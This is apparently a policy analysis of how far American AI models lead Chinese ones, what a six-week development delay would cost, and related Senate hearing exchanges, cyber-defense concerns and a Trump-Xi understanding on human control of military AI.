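In May, Michael put the American lead at 6 to 12 months and said it had grown by "a few months" in the last evaluation from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He probably meant a test of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published on May 1. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek about eight months behind the best American models, which fits Michael's range. But CAISI reported no increase in the lead and wrote that the gap tends to be roughly eight months, so Michael may have had another comparison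 in mind.

CAISI ran the models on nine sets of tasks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task. The difference between the two scores determines the model's chance of success on that task.

Eight months can make a large difference. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

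DeepSeek's model looked only about two months behind on the tests the company chose. The choice matters because models get similar scores on easy tests. On a set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

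This is a reason to distrust estimates that express the gap as a single percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent, down from 9 percent a month earlier. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) cites an even smaller gap from Stanford's yearly AI Index. Neither figure shows how long China would need to catch up.

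In July, CAISI (2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. About a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking. Moonshot had presented K3 as comparable to those models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Tested on 41 real flaws in browser software, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so on 20 of them on average.

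By late October, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 3 points behind the best American model in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind on what appears to be the same index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). New American models probably account for the change. The size of the American lead can therefore vary a lot depending on which country released a model most recently.

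In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that the gap between American and Chinese AI models could widen to as much as nine months as the United States restricts chips and cracks down on copying.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael, May | Not specified | US ahead by 6 to 12 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on nine sets of tasks | 8 months |
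| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | Level with a model from December 2025 |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network | Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, the best American models 28.5 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June | Overall performance | 6 percent |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | Overall performance of the top models | 2.7 percent |
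| Officials and experts, August | Their own judgment | About 6 months |
| EconoTimes, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and one earlier American model | Caught up within 93 days |

Six months is a fair middle estimate of the lead, which could be anywhere from about three months to nine. The tests cover only released models, so the lead could be quite different if either country's companies are holding back much better ones.

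### What a six-week delay would cost

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment. If every American company went further and made no progress at all for six weeks, the effect on the American lead would be simple to calculate.

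Assume that China is 26 weeks behind and keeps advancing at its usual pace, and that the American companies return to their own usual pace afterward. China then gains six weeks, and the lead shrinks from 26 weeks to 20, a loss of 23 percent. The table repeats the calculation for longer delays and for the range of estimates above:

| Total American delay | If China is 13 weeks behind | If China is 26 weeks behind | If China is 39 weeks behind |
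|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | US ahead by 7 | US ahead by 20 | US ahead by 33 |
| 12 weeks | US ahead by 1 | US ahead by 14 | US ahead by 27 |
| 26 weeks | China ahead by 13 | Level | US ahead by 13 |
| 52 weeks | China ahead by 39 | China ahead by 26 | China ahead by 13 |

A single six-week halt would leave the United States ahead in every column, so an official who says the country can't slow down at all is overstating the case. But Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and the bottom row shows that a year's delay would use up the whole lead on any of these estimates if China doesn't slow down as well. This is true whether companies halt for the full year or spread the delay over several years by working more slowly.

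Amodei proposes holding China back too, by limiting chip sales and stopping the copying of American models. If Ahmed's upper figure is right, such measures could add about three months to a six-month lead, twice what the six-week halt would take away.

The calculation may also understate the case for a slowdown because it treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Chinese companies could keep distilling the American models already available during a halt, so they might catch up just as fast. But distillation is much better for catching up with a leader than for overtaking one. To the extent that China depends on it, the bottom row of the table should read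 "level" instead of "China ahead."

Several things could make a delay more damaging than the table shows. American researchers might leave for companies abroad, or China might speed up once its own AI systems started doing more of the research. A temporary halt could also last longer than planned, and the one in the Sanders-Casar bill easily might.

Anthropic's actual delay is far smaller than the one in the example. It affects only one company's next large model, while smaller-scale research continues and competitors can carry on. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or less than 2 percent of a six-month lead. The comparison is rough because the estimate does not measure the lead over China, but two to three days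 would give China almost nothing. The delay also gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare, and most of its value will depend on how much safer Anthropic makes its own model in those six weeks.

### Senator Slotkin's challenge

Slotkin raised a different objection at the May hearing, complaining that the administration wasn't acting as if it wanted to win the race. She wants to win it and said she would not give in to people who see it with a "dark cloud" over it.

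"I cannot, for the life of me, understand two decisions," she told Michael. One was to let Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, sell some fairly advanced chips to China, which could not make them itself. The other was to pick a fight with Anthropic, whose models the military was already using on classified systems.

Michael described a debate within the industry about selling chips to China. One theory is that a country that can buy older American chips will come to rely on them and their programming tools, and will put less effort into making its own. He said the White House had accepted this theory and allowed sales of chips "two versions behind." Slotkin asked for evidence that China would become dependent instead of just stealing the technology. Michael replied that nobody could reverse engineer such chips without the whole chain of specialized factories and machines. He also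 said that the total under discussion for export was less than the 250,000 chips in the largest American data center.

Those were reasonable answers about theft and quantity. But he offered no evidence of dependence, which the policy relied on, and later events have not supported the theory. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under license, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was still many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Bessent is right, the sales did less harm than Slotkin feared, but only because China ordered so few chips. The Commerce Department tightened the limits the same week, including on chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent.

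Slotkin ran out of time before Michael could answer her question about Anthropic, but Senator Gary Peters asked about it too. Michael told him that Anthropic's contract prohibited using its system to manage battles, develop weapons, direct missile interception, or target an enemy's military infrastructure. He said the company could also shut the system off if it disliked how the military used it. Seven other suppliers had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

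If the contract was as Michael described it, he had a good reason to look for other suppliers, but a weaker one to blacklist Anthropic. Michael told Senator Mark Kelly that the ranking of the best models changes every few months and that OpenAI might soon have a better cyber model than Anthropic's Mythos. That is a sensible argument for using several suppliers. But it also implies that the Pentagon can do without the best model for a while, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the country can't spare a few weeks.

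Slotkin also asked officials from the Army, Navy and Air Force what it would cost to remove Anthropic from their classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that none of them knew and that the Pentagon went ahead anyway.

Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, overruled the Pentagon to make an exception for the National Security Agency's contract with Anthropic, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The revised contract drops the "any lawful use" language and restricts the use of Anthropic's tools on Americans' data. When the administration badly wanted a model, it accepted a limit close to one that Hegseth had rejected.

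This exception helps Slotkin with her other question at the hearing. She had introduced a bill to keep people involved in life-and-death decisions, require a human decision to launch nuclear weapons, and prohibit domestic surveillance, and she asked Michael how the country could keep its values and still win against an opponent without such rules. He talked about chips, power, innovation, investment and stopping theft, but did not say that her limits would make the United States lose its lead.

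Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official at the Council on Foreign Relations, shares much of Slotkin's view. He told the Times that the administration's export controls were "incoherent" because it had loosened them on China and then used them against an American company. Officials who accept months of disruption to punish a supplier are in a weak position to argue that a safety test would take too long. The race argument could still be correct even if the administration has handled the competition badly.

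### The need to defend the Pentagon's own networks

The military's best argument against delay is about defending its own computers. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defense command, made this argument on September 10, the same day as Michael's "doom loop" speech, when he said the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, to its "potential peril" (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*).

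Defenders used to concentrate on the most critical flaws, but Stanton said an attacker with AI can now find several minor ones and chain them together to do real damage. He added that zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a software maker has had no time to fix, had increased tenfold, and that "static defenses will not work." *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says* (Graham, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made a similar case that day for using technology to get more out of skilled staff.

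The test of Kimi K3 supports Stanton. The model was well behind its American rivals, but in one of ten attempts it completed the whole simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to break into. But even a model weaker than the world's best could threaten an old, badly patched military network. Moonshot planned to let anyone download K3, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

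A law that made the Pentagon wait six months before using any new model would be dangerous if it also applied to network defense, because attackers wouldn't wait. Senior NSA officials said that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without Mythos.

Slower development by frontier AI companies, however, gives defenders more time to repair old systems with the tools they have, if the most dangerous new hacking capabilities appear first in American models and reach China some months later. Much of that repair is routine. Stanton wants operators to install patches and upgrades when they come out, which the military neglected to do long before it had AI.

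Stanton also won't let anyone release an agent on his network without understanding what it is doing, because an unexpected change to the settings could cut off a soldier's radio during a firefight. He suggested trying agents out on a digital copy of the network first. The general sees the threat as clearly as anyone in the Pentagon, and he wants both faster patching and a check before deployment, which is close to what Blumenthal asked for.

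### Would China slow down too?

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Pentagon both assume that China would use an American pause to get ahead. According to Qi, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

Qi's article appeared on September 16 in Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. The commentators it quotes see little difference between Amodei and the officials who rejected his proposal, because they think both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, doubted that any company would slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, blamed zero-sum thinking in Washington and called for coordination among the major economies.

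State media show how Beijing wants foreigners to see the dispute, not necessarily what its leaders would accept in private. None of the commentators said whether China would match an American slowdown. Still, they identified a real difficulty for Amodei. He wants China to join in restraint eventually, but meanwhile wants to deny it chips so that the United States stays ahead. The chip limits make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they also make it look to China like a trick.

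The Times reported in August that some Chinese officials were talking privately about forms of arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said China wouldn't engage on nuclear arms or missile defense but seemed more interested in talking about AI, because it recognizes a gap that may favor the United States. If he is right, the American lead is useful in negotiations, and the best time to negotiate is before that lead shrinks.

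But private interest is not a commitment, and in mid-September both countries were still racing to build more powerful models while voicing concerns about the risks, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The Pentagon is probably right that China would not match a slowdown that the United States began alone and without talks. China might still accept some joint limits, as it apparently did in November.

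### The Trump-Xi understanding

President Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." (SI, for "super intelligence," is the administration's term for AI.) He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." Later in the interview, he said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

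The first of these versions covers any military decision, including a drone's choice of which tank to hit, while the others cover only major actions. Bessent did not say what counts as major. If the narrower version is correct, both countries could use fully autonomous drones as long as a general had ordered the battle.

"Involved" is also weaker than the Pentagon's own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment," because an officer who approves a list of targets without time to read it is still involved.

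Bessent said the understanding included other safeguards, but AsiaOne's account mentions no means of verifying them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Verification would be very hard because satellite images, which can be used to count missile silos, can't show whether a person or a program chose a target. Inspectors would need to see software and records that both militaries keep secret, and either side could change the software after the inspectors left.

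The two countries could take smaller steps that don't require inspections, such as publishing their rules on autonomous weapons, agreeing on what "major" means, or setting up a direct line for explaining accidents. They have something to build on, since Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

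The understanding would not slow AI development in either country or the military's adoption of AI. Bessent said that competition with China had "nothing to do" with the agreement and would not affect it. If the president can accept human involvement without endangering the American lead, his officials can't easily tell Congress that a law requiring it would make the United States lose the race.

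### Weighing the loss against the danger

Hegseth wrote in January that moving too slowly was the greater risk, but the Pentagon has published no estimates to support this claim. The critics also have few numbers.

If losing control of an AI and losing a war to China would be equally bad, a delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of the first by more than it raises the chance of the second. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the danger from AI at more than 10 percent within a decade. Using a delay well enough to remove a tenth of that danger would lower it by at least one percentage point. The Pentagon would have to show that the same delay raised the chance of defeat by more than that. It might be able to show this for a year's halt that China ignored, but doing so would be much harder for a six-week delay, which would probably leave the United States with most of its lead.

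Someone who puts the danger at a hundredth of Hubinger's estimate will reach a different answer. Losing control of an AI and losing a war may also not be equally bad. An AI that nobody can control would threaten China as well as the United States, while a lost war could range from a setback in the Pacific to a catastrophe.

A delay can also help the United States compete with China. Michael complained in May that China was copying American models and warned of poor security at American companies. If a thief can take a model's weights soon after a company finishes it, building the next one faster mainly helps the thief. A company that spends six weeks securing its systems may lengthen the American lead.

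The benefit of slowing down depends on what people do with the time. Companies that paused and tested nothing would give up part of the lead over China without becoming any safer. The same is true of the Pentagon. Oliverio reported that its responsible-AI office was badly short of staff, so another six weeks with each new model would achieve little until the office had enough people to use the time.
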